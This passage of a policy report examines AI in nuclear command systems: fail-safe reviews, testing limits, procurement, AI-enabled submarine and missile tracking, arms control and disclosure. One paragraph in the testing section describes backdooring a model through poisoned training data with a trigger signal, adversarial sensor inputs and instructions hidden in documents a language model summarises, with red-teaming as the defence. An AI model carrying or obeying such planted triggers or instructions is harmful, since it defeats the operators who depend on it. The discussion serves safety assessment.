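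Congress ordered the second review in section 1644 of the fiscal year 2022 defence authorisation act, citing new threats from cyber operations, space and information warfare. According to the Nuclear Threat Initiative, which worked with Congress on the mandate, the review ended in 2024 and Congress received a briefing. Berghofer assumed in October 2025 that the briefing had not taken place, but the Nuclear Threat Initiative is more likely to be right because it was closer to the process. She also noted that the Trump administration had made no public statement about the findings or carrying them out.

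Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the second review has led to any faults being fixed. The review also ended more than a year before the Defense Department adopted its "AI-first" strategy in January 2026, so any conclusions the committee reached about AI were based on a system under less pressure to adopt it.

U.S. Code's *Chapter 24* also requires certain American officials to assess the safety, security and reliability of their own nuclear delivery platforms and command and control system every even-numbered year. These assessments are more frequent than a fail-safe review but less independent. Hayes (2026), in *Analysis of USSTRATCOM SI 526-01*, argues that Strategic Command's methods for estimating the reliability of its command procedures and weapons may give commanders false confidence. If he is right, an outside committee should check officials' methods as well as their figures.

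### What other states do

France has strong safeguards, though French officials tend to avoid the term "fail-safe" because they regard their system as specific to France. The system, called *Contrôle gouvernemental* and set out in the Defence Code, separates the people responsible for the security of nuclear weapons from those who would carry out an order to use them. The government reports to parliament on the system and last revised it substantially in 2024, to deal with new threats to information systems.

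The United Kingdom has published less, and no single public document describes its safeguards. A secretive body called the Strategic Systems Performance Assessment and Analysis Group appears to audit the weaknesses of the British deterrent. Berghofer found only one recent discussion in Parliament, in March 2023, when Lord Browne asked whether Britain would hold a review like the American one.

Elsewhere there has been more discussion than action. The Nuclear Threat Initiative and its partners have held workshops with experts and officials from China, France, the United Kingdom, India and Pakistan. In 2023 the former Russian foreign minister Igor Ivanov and former Western officials called for every nuclear-weapon state to review its own systems. Neither the workshops nor this call commits any government. The term "fail-safe" also does not translate easily into Chinese or Russian, and Berghofer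 suggests that the five nuclear-weapon states start with a shared glossary.

Some states without nuclear weapons worry that measures like these will become a substitute for disarmament. Berghofer accepts that the fear has some basis but thinks nuclear-armed states should still have to explain how they keep their arsenals safe. The objection matters for diplomacy at Non-Proliferation Treaty meetings, but it is not a reason for nuclear-armed states to leave their own faults uncorrected.

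*Avoiding Nuclear War Through Nuclear Failsafe* (Andreasen, 2024) calls failsafe on a global scale the best way to reduce the risk of nuclear blunders. That may be too strong, because experts in the 2024 forecasts expected a crisis communications network to reduce risk slightly more.

A government could show that it had held a proper review, without revealing any weakness, by publishing the committee's terms of reference, its members' names, the date legislators were briefed, and how many recommendations the government accepted, rejected and completed. If it publishes none of this, legislators should suspect that it has not acted on the report.

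### Reviews that take account of AI

In September 2026 the Nuclear Threat Initiative proposed "AI-informed" fail-safe reviews in every country with nuclear weapons. Isabelle Williams, a senior director there, argues that earlier reviews may have made three assumptions that AI undermines: that systems behave largely as their designers intended, that human judgment is central to decisions, and that testers can adequately validate a technology.

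Each assumption affects what a committee has to examine. If a model can behave in ways its designers did not intend, its design documents are a poor guide to its faults. If officers rely on AI-generated assessments, a diagram showing that a person makes the decision gives little information about who influences that decision. If tests cannot establish whether a model is safe, the committee has to ask what would limit the damage when the model is wrong.

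Williams also wants reviews to cover AI beyond NC3, in intelligence analysis, cyber operations and targeting. A committee would therefore need to start with an inventory of the AI that feeds the nuclear system, including tools in ordinary intelligence offices. For each tool, the inventory should record the supplier, the version, the data it uses and the decisions that depend on it. The committee could then choose a few tools and trace their output to the president's briefing.

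The timing of reviews is a bigger problem than their scope. Three decades passed between the two American reviews, but an AI supplier may replace its model within months. A better arrangement would combine a full independent review every few years with a small permanent team that examines each major change as it happens. This team would have to report to someone other than the officials who want the software, or it would soon become another stage in their approval process.

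Reviewers will also find problems that have no proven remedy. The European Leadership Network's *Firebreaks*, a joint project with the Arms Control Association and the Berkeley Risk and Security Lab, describes existing recommendations on AI in nuclear operations as "tentative and scattershot". The three organisations plan to draw up specific measures, test them in tabletop exercises based on American conditions, and then ask experts whether they would suit other nuclear-armed states. A review committee could use such exercises to compare remedies before recommending one.

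### Why ordinary software tests are not enough

An early-warning model is harder to test than ordinary software. It may not be used in a real nuclear attack until years after it enters service, and a serious error could be impossible to correct afterwards. A company testing ordinary software usually knows what the program should do with a given input. It can run thousands of realistic cases, then fix the remaining faults after release when customers complain.

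Testers have to simulate attacks because they lack real cases. But a simulation contains only what its designers thought to include, so a test designed before the 1960 false alarm might have left out the moonrise that caused it. The Office for Nuclear Regulation, Britain's civil nuclear regulator, warns in a report on AI that testing may miss unusual cases. Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable also described AI models as "spiky", meaning that they can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly poor at a similar one. Good results on many kinds of false alarm therefore give only limited assurance that a model will handle a new kind.

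Nuclear software also faces deliberate attack. An attacker may add false examples to the training data so that the model behaves normally until it receives a particular signal. Testers who don't know the signal may see nothing wrong however long they test. An attacker could also alter a sensor's input just enough to cause a misclassification, or hide instructions in a document that a language model will summarise. Testers look for these weaknesses by red-teaming, in which specialists play the attacker. Even if the red team fails to get in, the system may still have a weakness that a foreign intelligence service with more time and money could find.

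A good test result can also go out of date. A model's performance may change when the world no longer resembles its training data, which specialists call drift. For example, a rival may introduce a missile with a different heat signature, or a new satellite may record heat differently. Updates cause a similar problem, since a change that improves performance on one task can worsen performance on another. Testers should therefore approve one exact version for one specific use, keep test cases that the developers have never seen, and run them again after every change.

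Secrecy makes it hard for the people who build AI models to work with the people who use them in nuclear systems. Engineers who understand a commercial model may not have clearance to see how officers use it, and the officers may not be able to send the engineers their data. Many nuclear systems are also air-gapped, meaning they have no connection to outside networks. The Federation of American Scientists suggests new ways for developers, operators, evaluators and national laboratories to collaborate securely. Without these, a government could end up relying on a company's public test results, which come from different data and tasks than its own.

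The last difference is that testers have to evaluate people and software together. Research on automation bias suggests that an accurate model can make a team worse if its users stop checking its output. A useful trial would give the same warnings to officers working alone, to the software alone and to officers using the software. If officers do better alone than with the software, the government should not buy it, even if it scores well by itself.

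### The Federation's proposed framework

The Federation of American Scientists' policy memo *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes a plan for the US government to address these concerns. Strategic Command, the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), two Pentagon policy offices and the National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the warheads, would write a standard risk assessment framework. Strategic Command and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office would then apply it.

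The plan calls for three kinds of test. Evaluators would measure how often a model invents false information on data similar to what it would handle in service. They would observe operators using it in realistic conditions, including when the operators are tired, distracted or under pressure. They would also run test attacks on the software and its users to see how they respond. The tests would be stricter where a failure could affect escalation, so a tool that models the ageing of warheads would face less scrutiny than one that supports decisions in a crisis. The warhead tool still needs protection, because it could leak weapons data.

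The memo also proposes that DARPA and the digital office join the Nuclear Weapons Council, the body of senior officials that oversees the modernisation of American nuclear weapons. The council could then consider AI risks before it approves a programme, when changing the design is still fairly cheap.

The plan's main weakness is that the testing would not be independent. Strategic Command would help write and apply the tests, then use the software that passed. It has to take part because nobody else knows the operational conditions as well, but another body should make the final decision on whether a system passes. The memo does not give anyone a veto or set a passing score. A government that adopted the plan should add both and send the test results to the fail-safe committee.

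### A numerical ceiling on accidental launch

Setting a passing score requires deciding how much risk of accidental launch is acceptable. Saltini and Pan (2024), in *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop*, propose that states agree on a maximum probability, such as less than 1 in 10,000,000 a year. Each state could choose its own combination of AI, older software and people, as long as the whole system stayed below the limit.

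The idea comes from the regulation of civil nuclear reactors in the United States. Regulators once prescribed safety features without calculating how likely each accident was. After a 1975 study quantified the risks, regulators gradually began to set targets for outcomes. By 1986 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission had a benchmark that a large release of radioactive material should happen less than once in 1,000,000 years of reactor operation. The commission explains the approach using the example of a skydiver. The regulator requires the parachute to open above 5,000 feet and lets the skydiver choose between a rip-cord and an automatic device.

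Saltini and Pan think an outcome target suits AI better than a list of rules, because the technology changes quickly and states will use it in different ways. They also argue that a promise to keep a human in the loop may create a false sense of security, because it puts no limit on how likely an accident is.

The ceiling is far below forecasters' estimates of today's danger. Experts in the 2024 study gave a 1.3% chance of nuclear use on a false alarm, which is roughly 1 in 500 a year if spread evenly over about six years. If all nine nuclear-armed states only just met the ceiling, the combined risk would be about 1 in 1,100,000 a year, more than 2,000 times lower. Even the superforecasters' much smaller estimate is over 100 times too high.

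Because of this gap, a strict regulator could reject a tool that makes a country safer. If a state's present risk is 1 in 10,000 a year and a new AI filter would halve it, the remaining risk would still be 500 times the ceiling. Saltini and Pan's broader goal, that AI should not increase the risk of nuclear use, avoids this problem and is a better first test. Engineers can run the old and new systems on the same recorded data and compare their errors without knowing the total risk.

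### Why testing cannot prove the number

Statisticians can use a run of successful tests to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate. If each test fails independently with probability p, the chance of n tests without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives the largest p consistent with the result at 95% confidence. When p is small, this limit is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three.

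| Failure rate to rule out | Trials needed, with no failures |
|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million |
| 1 in 10,000,000 | 30 million |

Since the ceiling applies to a year of operation, a direct test would take 30 million years without an accidental launch, or about 47 million years with one. The nine nuclear-armed states have possessed these weapons for a combined total of only about 500 years, with no publicly known accidental launch. By the rule of three, that record excludes only an average rate above about 0.6% a year for each state, which is 60,000 times the ceiling.

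Computers can run simulations much faster than real time. If one computer took a minute to simulate a year, 1,000 computers could simulate 30 million years in about three weeks. But the result would hold only for the simulated world, not for anything its designers had left out.

Analysts can help by dividing the problem into smaller parts. Saltini and Pan recommend event trees, which start with one fault and follow each way the safeguards might stop it or fail. In their example, an AI system produces false data about a threat. Other systems may correct the data, or operators may check it against the original source. If both safeguards fail, the false data leads to a recommendation to strike.

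The table adds invented numbers to a tree of this kind, with the leader's decision as a last safeguard.

| Stage | Assumed rate | Evidence needed, with no failures |
|---|---|---|
| AI falsely reports an attack | Once in 10 years | 30 years of operation |
| Other systems fail to correct it | 1 in 100 | 300 trials |
| Operators fail to catch it | 1 in 100 | 300 trials |
| The leader orders a launch | 1 in 100 | 300 trials |

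Multiplying the four rates gives 1 in 10,000,000 a year, which equals the ceiling. The tests are now much smaller, and engineers could run 300 trials of the correcting systems within weeks. The rates in the other rows are harder to test. Nobody wants to wait 30 years to approve a warning system. No president will take part in 300 exercises, and one who did would know that they weren't real.

The multiplication also assumes that the safeguards fail independently. Suppose 1 in every 1,000 false reports comes from corrupted data that also misleads the correcting systems, the operators and the leader. These cases alone would create a 1 in 10,000 chance of an accidental launch each year, 1,000 times the ceiling. Testing each safeguard separately would not reveal the problem, and even 300 trials of the whole chain would have only a 26% chance of including at least one such case.

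An event tree is therefore more useful for finding weak points than for producing a trustworthy total. In this example, it shows that engineers should look for a shared source of data before trying to improve any one safeguard. They could also add a simple monitor that uses fixed rules to limit what the AI can pass on, as the Office for Nuclear Regulation's report recommends for AI in general. Engineers can check a short list of rules far more thoroughly than they can check a large model.

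Saltini and Pan acknowledge that such methods struggle with human behaviour and safety culture, and they would keep several layers of safeguards whatever the calculated risk. They also accept that states may be unable to quantify the risk with confidence, or may find even the lowest achievable risk unacceptable. They still think the attempt would be worthwhile because it would expose the limits of promises about human control.

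However, the risk of failure is easier to estimate for civil reactors than for nuclear warning systems. Reactor engineers have long records of how often pumps and valves fail, and those failures are not timed to do the most harm. An enemy who has corrupted a warning model can make it fail at the worst moment, so its peacetime failure rate may be a poor guide to its reliability in a crisis. Other states also could not check the calculation. A government should use the ceiling as a design target at home, but should not present it to the public or to a rival as a proven level of safety.

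### Buying AI from companies

The United States government built its nuclear weapons, but private companies develop most advanced AI. A government that uses their models depends on the companies' engineers and design choices. Its contract with the developer is therefore a safety measure, and the terms are easiest to settle before the armed forces come to rely on the product.

A contract for any AI near a nuclear system should at least:

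- fix the exact version in use and forbid changes without a new test
- give government testers access to the model and to information about its training data
- require the company to report faults that it finds in the same model elsewhere
- name the permitted uses, so that a new use needs a new approval
- let the armed forces keep the approved version for long enough to replace it if the company withdraws

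Participants in the Federation of American Scientists roundtable wanted the leading AI developers to adopt voluntary red lines against putting their systems in charge of a nuclear launch. Such a narrow commitment is easy to make, like governments' promises to keep the final decision with humans. It would matter more if it also covered software that drafts strike options or judges whether an attack is real.

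A dispute in early 2026 tested how far a supplier's conditions can bind a military customer. In late February the Pentagon gave Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, a deadline over the safeguards on its AI. The Federation of American Scientists regards the case as a lesson for everyone who works on AI and nuclear weapons, because it shows the tension when industry and government want different things. Although the dispute concerned military AI broadly, not nuclear command specifically, it shows that a large customer can press a company to reconsider its limits, and that an armed force can suddenly become unsure of its access to a model.

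Relying on companies to prevent nuclear misuse would be unwise even if they all had good intentions. If one refuses a contract, a less cautious competitor may accept it. The armed forces could also use a model that anyone can download. A company can change its policy, replace its management or lose a dispute over what a contract clause means. Once its software runs on an air-gapped network, the company cannot see whether officers are keeping to the terms unless the government lets company staff inspect the system.

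| Who | What they can enforce | What limits them |
|---|---|---|
| Defence ministry | Can refuse software that fails its tests and withhold payment | Needs the developer's help to understand the model |
| AI company | Can decline a contract, or go to court over a breach | Cannot see classified use from outside |
| Legislature | Can forbid spending, demand reports and order a review | Needs access to secrets and expert staff |
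| Fail-safe committee | Can demand evidence, if its mandate allows | Can only recommend corrections |
| Courts | Can enforce contracts and binding laws | Rarely learn of faults in secret systems |

The legislature is in the strongest position because it controls the budget and can bind both the ministry and its suppliers. It could write the limits on nuclear use into law, so that every supplier faces the same rule and no company loses business by insisting on it. The companies' most valuable contribution is their knowledge of how their models fail. A law requiring them to report serious faults to cleared government testers would use that knowledge without letting a private firm decide what the armed forces may do.

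## Limiting AI that threatens other states' nuclear forces

A state may fear that a rival's AI will help find and destroy its missiles before it can use them. Even thorough testing of its own warning software and other systems cannot remove that danger, because the rival's submarine hunters, hackers and missile forces operate the AI. Most of this AI is also outside nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so promises of human control don't cover it.

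### Finding missiles and submarines

A rival's satellites, drones, radars and sonars may pick up traces of mobile missiles and submarines, but analysts can't review all the data before it goes out of date. AI could sort the data much faster and combine reports from different sensors. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how drones could watch the trucks that carry and launch missiles while software merges their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors placed in advance in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could report a submarine on its way to patrol.

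Several states are working on better ways to track submarines. The US Office of Naval Research's Task Force Ocean project aimed to train software to track them better than people can. Su and colleagues cite a test in December 2023 in which Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States used AI on sonar data to track Chinese submarines. They also report claims that China is pursuing an "Underwater Great Wall" of uncrewed vehicles, which would wait in narrow passages and help crewed ships expose an enemy's position. Despite this strong interest, none of these projects shows that any navy can follow a missile submarine throughout its patrol.

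### Attacks before launch and shared networks

An attacker could also try to stop missiles before launch through "left of launch" operations, such as breaking into command networks, disrupting communications or bombing the launchers. Su and colleagues expect AI to make cyber operations of this kind more powerful. The networks that carry warnings and orders are more likely targets than the warheads, since, according to Lawfare, the first nuclear weapons contained no computing equipment.

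A cyber operation can be dangerous even if it does no damage. Su and colleagues summarise a dialogue in which American and Chinese experts worried about spying inside nuclear command networks, attacks on civilian-military systems that accidentally affect nuclear operations, and third parties who want to provoke a war. A state that finds an intruder in its command network can't easily tell whether the intruder came to spy or to sabotage, because both need the same access.

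Specialists disagree about how much AI adds to this danger. Kimball warned in July 2026 that putting AI into nuclear operations would give attackers more ways to break in. Pranay Vaddi, the former White House official, told ChinaTalk that scholars may have focused a little too much on such weaknesses, given how slowly AI is entering nuclear decision support. Neither cites a case in which an attacker used AI against a nuclear system.

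Many systems serve both nuclear and conventional forces, which specialists call entanglement. *Impact of Military Artificial Intelligence on Nuclear Escalation Risk* (SIPRI, 2025) gives the example of American early-warning satellites, which detect both nuclear and non-nuclear attacks and can trigger missile defences. An enemy might attack these satellites only to help its conventional missiles get through, but the United States would also lose part of its warning of a nuclear attack. Russia's Iskander missiles can carry either kind of warhead, so an enemy that destroys a launcher may not know which kind it has hit.

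Several states have said that non-nuclear attacks could lead to nuclear war. France acknowledged in 2017 that incidents in cyberspace or outer space might do so. The 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to "significant non-nuclear strategic attacks". North Korea's 2022 law allows pre-emptive nuclear use in some cases, even against a state without nuclear weapons. In November 2024, Russia put more emphasis on attacks from air and space as grounds for nuclear use, and explicitly included drones.

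### From fear to early use or a larger arsenal

Suppose a state has 10 mobile missiles and learns that a rival has tested AI for tracking them. The rival keeps the results secret, so the state's planners can't tell how well the software works. They assume the worst and advise their leader to build more missiles and prepare to launch on warning. The rival sees new launchers and higher readiness, concludes that the state is becoming more aggressive, and spends more on tracking.

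Then, during a crisis, drones appear near the missile bases and the leader loses contact with two launchers. This could be a technical fault or the start of an attack. If the leader believes that the remaining missiles will be destroyed within hours, firing them may seem better than losing them. This could happen even if the rival never intended to attack and its software doesn't work.

The table shows why the planners would want more missiles. It gives the chance that no missile survives an attack, assuming that the attack has the same chance of destroying each missile and that the outcomes are independent.

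| Missiles | 50% chance of destroying each | 90% chance | 99% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1% | 35% | 90% |
| 50 | Almost zero | 0.5% | 61% |
| 100 | Almost zero | 0.003% | 37% |

If a rival has a 90% chance of destroying each missile, going from 10 missiles to 50 cuts the chance of losing all of them from 35% to 0.5%. This fits SIPRI's judgment that large and varied arsenals will probably remain fairly secure, while smaller ones, such as those of India, Pakistan and North Korea, may become more vulnerable.

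However, the chances of finding each launcher may not be independent. If AI learns to recognise a feature that every launcher of one type shares, building more of that type won't help much. A state that fears such a breakthrough has reason to add different kinds of weapons, and these may alarm its rivals even more.

China is the clearest real case of the peacetime half of this chain. SIPRI thinks China is probably expanding its arsenal partly because it worries about advanced American conventional weapons, which will become increasingly autonomous. AI is only part of that worry, and China may have other motives. Pakistan has developed missiles that carry several warheads, partly in response to Indian missile defences that Pakistani analysts say incorporate AI.

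A state that fears for its own nuclear forces could also abandon the safeguards it has adopted at home. Horowitz argues that the less a government trusts its ability to retaliate, the more likely it is to use AI in its nuclear systems in dangerous ways. He also notes that AI could speed up conventional war so much that leaders expect to lose before they have time to think, which would give them another reason to launch on warning or delegate the launch decision. But nuclear planners have always had to allow for a conventional defeat, so a faster one might change less than it seems.

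### How close this is

To destroy a mobile missile, an attacker has to find it, pass its location to a weapon, and have the weapon arrive before the launcher drives away. If the weapon arrives 30 minutes after the launcher is found, a launcher travelling at 40 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Roads and terrain narrow the search, but the attacker has to succeed against every launcher at about the same time, while their crews are trying to hide.

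If an armed drone already circling overhead can strike within 90 seconds, the same launcher can travel only one kilometre in that time, and the area it could be in shrinks to about three square kilometres. Armed drones near missile bases are therefore more threatening than better satellite images alone. But the attacker would first have to get many drones past the enemy's air defences.

Submarines are harder to find. An underwater drone that hunts them has to be quiet, or the submarine's crew will hear it, and it has to stay at sea for a long time on a small battery. It also can't easily send its position through water, so commanders may learn of a detection late. Horowitz thinks monitoring submarines would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve. This applies even to British and Chinese submarines, which have to go through known narrow passages.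 Navies can respond with quieter submarines, decoys and changes of route, and Vaddi expects them to use AI to avoid detection too.

Experts disagree mainly about the next decade. SIPRI expects key parts of technologically advanced states' retaliatory forces to survive in the near term. Vaddi doesn't think transparent oceans are close, but he says even a 10% increase in the risk to American submarines might change how the United States deploys its forces. His former colleague Chris McGuire is "profoundly worried" and would not bet on submarines staying hidden for the next five to ten years. He would still build the new Columbia-class submarines because he considers them too important to give up. AI Frontiers' *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* calls a successful disarming strike nearly impossible today but argues that AI-assisted research could change this by the mid-2030s.

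None of these assessments includes a measured detection rate, which any navy would keep secret. Faster progress in AI makes the later forecasts more plausible, but software alone can't put thousands of sensors on the seabed or give a drone a bigger battery. For now, the greater danger is that a state with a small arsenal will believe its missiles are exposed. A state that buys submarines meant to last for decades still has to plan for the possibility that McGuire is right.

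### The forecast on detectable submarines

Williams and colleagues found in 2024 that the median participant's forecast of nuclear catastrophe did not change if submarines became more detectable. Almost half of the participants could still have expected a large effect, because a median stays the same if just over half expect none.

There are good reasons to think the median participant was right. A state whose submarines are exposed may still have missiles in silos and on trucks, and a rival needs a reason to start a nuclear war as well as an opportunity. The median participant did think that violent conflict between Russia and NATO would triple the risk, and the median expert thought a Chinese invasion of Taiwan would roughly double it.

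Participants also spread the risk fairly evenly over five rivalries, and submarines are more important in some than in others. Suppose exposed submarines doubled the risk in one rivalry and had no effect on the other four. The total would rise by only a fifth, from 5% to 6%, and someone who thinks in round numbers might leave it at 5%.

Yet a rise of a fifth would be as large as the cut that experts expected from fail-safe reviews. "More detectable" could also mean anything from an occasional sighting to continuous tracking. And the same advances in AI might expose submarines and mobile missiles together, leaving a state with no safe alternative. Submarine tracking therefore belongs on a list of dangers, though the forecast is a fair reason not to put it at the top.

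### The case for keeping these capabilities

Supporters of such capabilities argue that they would save lives if deterrence failed. A state that can destroy half of an enemy's missiles before they launch may lose far fewer cities. Strategists call this damage limitation. The state's threats to defend an ally may also be more believable, because it would suffer less in a nuclear war.

AI could reduce the number of nuclear weapons a state needs. Vaddi gives the example of a mobile launcher in a forest, for which the United States might have to reserve two or three nuclear weapons because its reported position is slightly out of date. A conventional weapon already nearby could destroy the launcher instead, which in time might allow a smaller nuclear force and make arms control easier.

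But a state that limited the damage from retaliation could still suffer a devastating attack. If it destroyed 90 of a rival's 100 missiles, the remaining ten would be enough to kill millions of people. An online essay, *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, concludes that a state with a large technological lead might be able to carry out a disarming strike, but not with enough certainty to justify trying. Nikita Lalwani and Sam Winter-Levy, who wrote about AI and deterrence for Foreign Affairs, argued on the 80,000 Hours podcast that AI can't give any state total dominance as long as its rivals can still retaliate.

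Damage limitation also works only if the enemy waits. A leader who expects to lose most of their missiles has a reason to fire first, so the capability may hasten the attack it was meant to blunt. North Korea is the hardest case because its small arsenal makes it the most tempting target for a disarming strike, and its law already provides for using nuclear weapons pre-emptively. The argument for damage limitation is weakest against Russia, which has too many weapons for an attacker to be confident of destroying nearly all of them.

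### What one state can do alone

The most reliable step for a state that feels exposed is to protect its own forces, because this doesn't depend on a rival's promises. It can use decoys, move its missiles unpredictably, make its submarines quieter, give its leaders several ways to send an order, and use AI to defend its command networks. These steps cost money, but they are less likely than new silos to alarm a rival because they don't add weapons.

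The United States, Russia and China have little reason to refuse such protection in principle, but they may not make it a priority. One reason is that rivals can count missiles, while good decoys and secure cables deter only if the enemy knows they exist. Some protective steps also create new dangers. If China kept more warheads on its missiles instead of storing them separately, it could launch them faster but would have less time to intervene after a mistake. Horowitz notes that uncrewed submarines or bombers could help a state with few weapons keep some of them out of reach for months, but nobody would be on board to make judgment calls in a crisis.

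Separating nuclear from conventional networks would make an attack on one less likely to be mistaken for an attack on the other. A state could start with early-warning systems and the links that carry launch orders. It would have to pay for additional satellites and communications, and would lose the flexibility of shared systems. It might also lose some protection, since an enemy may hesitate to attack a network that nuclear forces use, and a purely nuclear network would be easier to identify.

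The Pentagon is moving away from separating its conventional and nuclear systems. In October 2024, Kimball reports, the commander of US nuclear forces spoke of AI's potential "for more effective integration of conventional and nuclear capabilities". Russia and China might refuse to separate theirs because weapons that can carry either type of warhead leave an enemy unsure which one it faces. Full separation is therefore unlikely, but any of the three countries could keep future AI tools for conventional operations off its nuclear networks without replacing any satellites.

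### What rivals could agree

States could pledge not to attack each other's nuclear command systems with missiles or cyberattacks. Each would give up the chance to prevent retaliation by cutting leaders off from their forces. The United States might refuse because it wants to keep that option in case a nuclear war has already begun. China or Russia might refuse because American nuclear command satellites and communications also support conventional forces, and they would want to disrupt those systems in a war over Taiwan or in Europe. The pledge would be easier to accept if it covered only systems that serve nuclear forces alone, so states would benefit more from it if they first separated their nuclear and conventional networks.

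A pledge that covers cyber operations would also have to deal with spying. States are unlikely to give up spying, and access gained for it can be used for sabotage within minutes. They could more realistically promise not to disable or alter another state's nuclear systems. Nobody could fully verify compliance, but a state that discovered sabotage could protest a clear breach, and a government that had made the promise would have to ask its own hackers what they were doing in such networks.

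Restraint in tracking submarines faces even stronger resistance. Vaddi can imagine countries agreeing in calmer times not to track each other's missile submarines, but he doubts that the United States would give up an area in which it is probably far ahead. The same sonar finds attack submarines, which threaten warships, so a navy that stopped using it would expose its own fleet. Russia and China would gain the most from American restraint, but they would have to stop tracking American submarines in return, and they could not be sure that the United States had stopped tracking theirs.

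Rules on conduct would be less demanding. Su and colleagues suggest building on the agreements between Washington and Moscow on incidents at sea (1972) and dangerous military activities (1989). States could agree not to send armed drones close to missile bases, and to keep uncrewed vehicles a set distance from any submarines they detect. They would lose some intelligence and the ability to strike immediately, but could still collect data from further away. A ban on armed drones near missile bases deserves priority because it targets the most threatening step in an attack on mobile missiles and the other side might notice a violation, although states would be least likely to obey it during a war.

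Kimball proposes that the five nuclear-weapon states freeze the number of their strategic launchers. These are the silos, submarine tubes, mobile launchers and bombers for long-range nuclear weapons. By his count, the United States and Russia each have fewer than 800, China has about 550, including silos that are still empty, and France and the United Kingdom have about 96 combined. He believes that a freeze would not weaken any state's deterrent and that states could monitor each other's compliance from a distance.

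A freeze would slow the arms race that fear of AI can worsen, but it would not limit AI. If tracking kept improving, a state under the freeze could no longer respond by building more launchers, which the table above shows to be a very attractive option. China has the strongest reason to refuse, since it would be permanently outnumbered while facing American conventional forces that it already fears. The United States might object that it has to deter both Russia and China, and Russia might object that it faces three nuclear-armed members of NATO. All three states could still put more warheads on existing missiles. The freeze would be easier to accept if it let states replace vulnerable launchers with better protected ones and came with limits on armed drones near missile bases.

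## Telling other states how AI is used

States that refuse to limit their submarine tracking or freeze their launchers can still tell each other what they use AI for. A state can do this alone and without giving up much. However, a careless disclosure can help an attacker, and a vague one may not reassure rivals.

### What disclosure can achieve

Planners who know little about a rival's AI tend to assume the worst. If they suspect that the rival lets software judge whether an attack is under way, they may expect the rival to fire on a false alarm, and so they may prepare to fire first. A believable statement from the rival that its officers make this judgment would remove one reason to prepare to fire first.

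Disclosing how a state uses AI reassures its rivals only if the truth is less alarming than what they fear. A navy that announced it was tracking submarines successfully with AI would confirm its rivals' suspicions. Disclosure therefore suits AI in a state's own warning and command systems better than AI used to find other states' weapons.

Vague statements can make matters worse. In March 2026 Richard Correll, the head of US Strategic Command, told Congress that "AI and ML [machine learning] are now integral to USSTRATCOM's mission", in a statement that Kimball quotes. Correll said that these tools help analyse and interpret large streams of data. That could mean sorting routine intelligence or judging whether missiles are on their way. A Chinese planner has to guess which, and will probably assume the more dangerous use.

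States also need to agree on what their terms mean. China and the United States use "NC3" differently, so if both governments declared that no AI controlled their NC3, they would be promising different things. Su and colleagues suggest that nuclear-armed states also jointly identify which attributes of AI systems they find destabilising.

Disclosure can also help governments reach firmer commitments. Two governments can't negotiate a limit on software that drafts strike options if neither will say whether it has such software. Once both have described their practice, negotiators can start by asking each side to keep to what it described.

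### How much to reveal

Kimball recommends José Ignacio Salamanca Friedlaender's article "Solving the AI-Induced Transparency Paradox in Nuclear Command and Control" (*Arms Control Today*, December 2025) for further discussion of barriers between AI and nuclear launch. The term "transparency paradox" fits a problem every government faces here, because the details that would most reassure a rival are often the ones that would most help it attack. A government can deal with this by revealing more in steps and stopping where the danger outweighs the benefit.

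The most limited disclosure is a general policy, such as a promise that people will decide whether to use nuclear weapons. A rival learns little from it and can exploit almost nothing in it.

Next, a government can list the functions from which it excludes AI. This is much more useful, because a rival then knows which mistakes software can't make unaided. But if the government lists five of six functions, hackers will look for AI in the sixth. An enemy also learns where the system depends on people, and might try to kill them or cut their communications. The government can reduce the first danger by stating that a function's absence from the list doesn't mean that AI performs it. It can reduce the second by saying that successors and backup crews exist, without revealing who or where they are.

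As a third step, a government can say who tests the software, whether the testers are independent, when they repeat the tests and who can refuse approval. It should keep the test cases and results secret. An attacker who knew how strong a heat signal must be to trigger an alarm could try to stay below that level, and one who knew the test cases could look for a situation the testers had missed. A precise timetable is also risky, because it could show when an old version was still in use or when engineers had taken a system offline.

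Most governments could safely go as far as sharing incident reports, but no further. These reports could help another state avoid the same mistake. If the United States had immediately published the cause of the 1960 moonrise alarm, for example, Soviet radar engineers could have checked their own designs. But an attacker could learn from a report on an uncorrected fault how to cause it again. Governments should therefore release reports only after the fault is fixed, and should describe the type of cause but leave out the sensor, the site and the exact time. If a false alarm might already have alarmed another state, the government should message that state directly without waiting for the repair.

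Incident reports are also hard to interpret. A state that reports four incidents a year may have worse software than one that reports none, or it may be looking harder for problems. If rivals treat each report as proof of incompetence, governments will stop reporting. Several states could agree to publish only their combined total, which would protect each of them from embarrassment but would also hide which state had a problem.

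Governments should keep secret training data, error rates, network maps, and the names of models and suppliers. These details would help hackers choose a target, and a rival can know who makes the decisions without them.

### A sample declaration

A state that uses AI to detect missile launches could publish something like this:

> In this declaration, "AI" means software trained on data, including language models, and "nuclear command" covers detecting and assessing an attack, advising the head of government, and sending and carrying out orders. AI does not decide whether an attack is under way or choose a response, and it cannot create, approve or alter an order to use nuclear weapons. We will give other states 60 days' notice before we change any of these limits. AI helps our officers detect possible missile launches, but they do not report an attack to the head of government based on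 its output alone. An authority outside the nuclear forces tests every version of this software before we use it, and can refuse approval. We will renew this declaration every January. Nothing in it prevents us from retaliating if an attack kills our leaders.

A rival learns from the declaration that a person stands between the software and the leader and that the state has promised to announce any change, but not which sensors the software reads, how often it is wrong or what officers use to check it. The declaration also confirms that the state uses AI in detection, which gives hackers a reason to probe its detection systems. The United States already faces this problem, because its use of highly automated early-warning software is public knowledge. A state whose use of AI is still secret might prefer to leave out the declaration's third paragraph.

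The promise to give notice matters because a government can change its software without anyone outside knowing. If January passes without a renewal, other states have a specific reason to ask why. The promise is weakest in wartime, when the government might want to change its practice quickly and has the strongest reason not to tell anyone.

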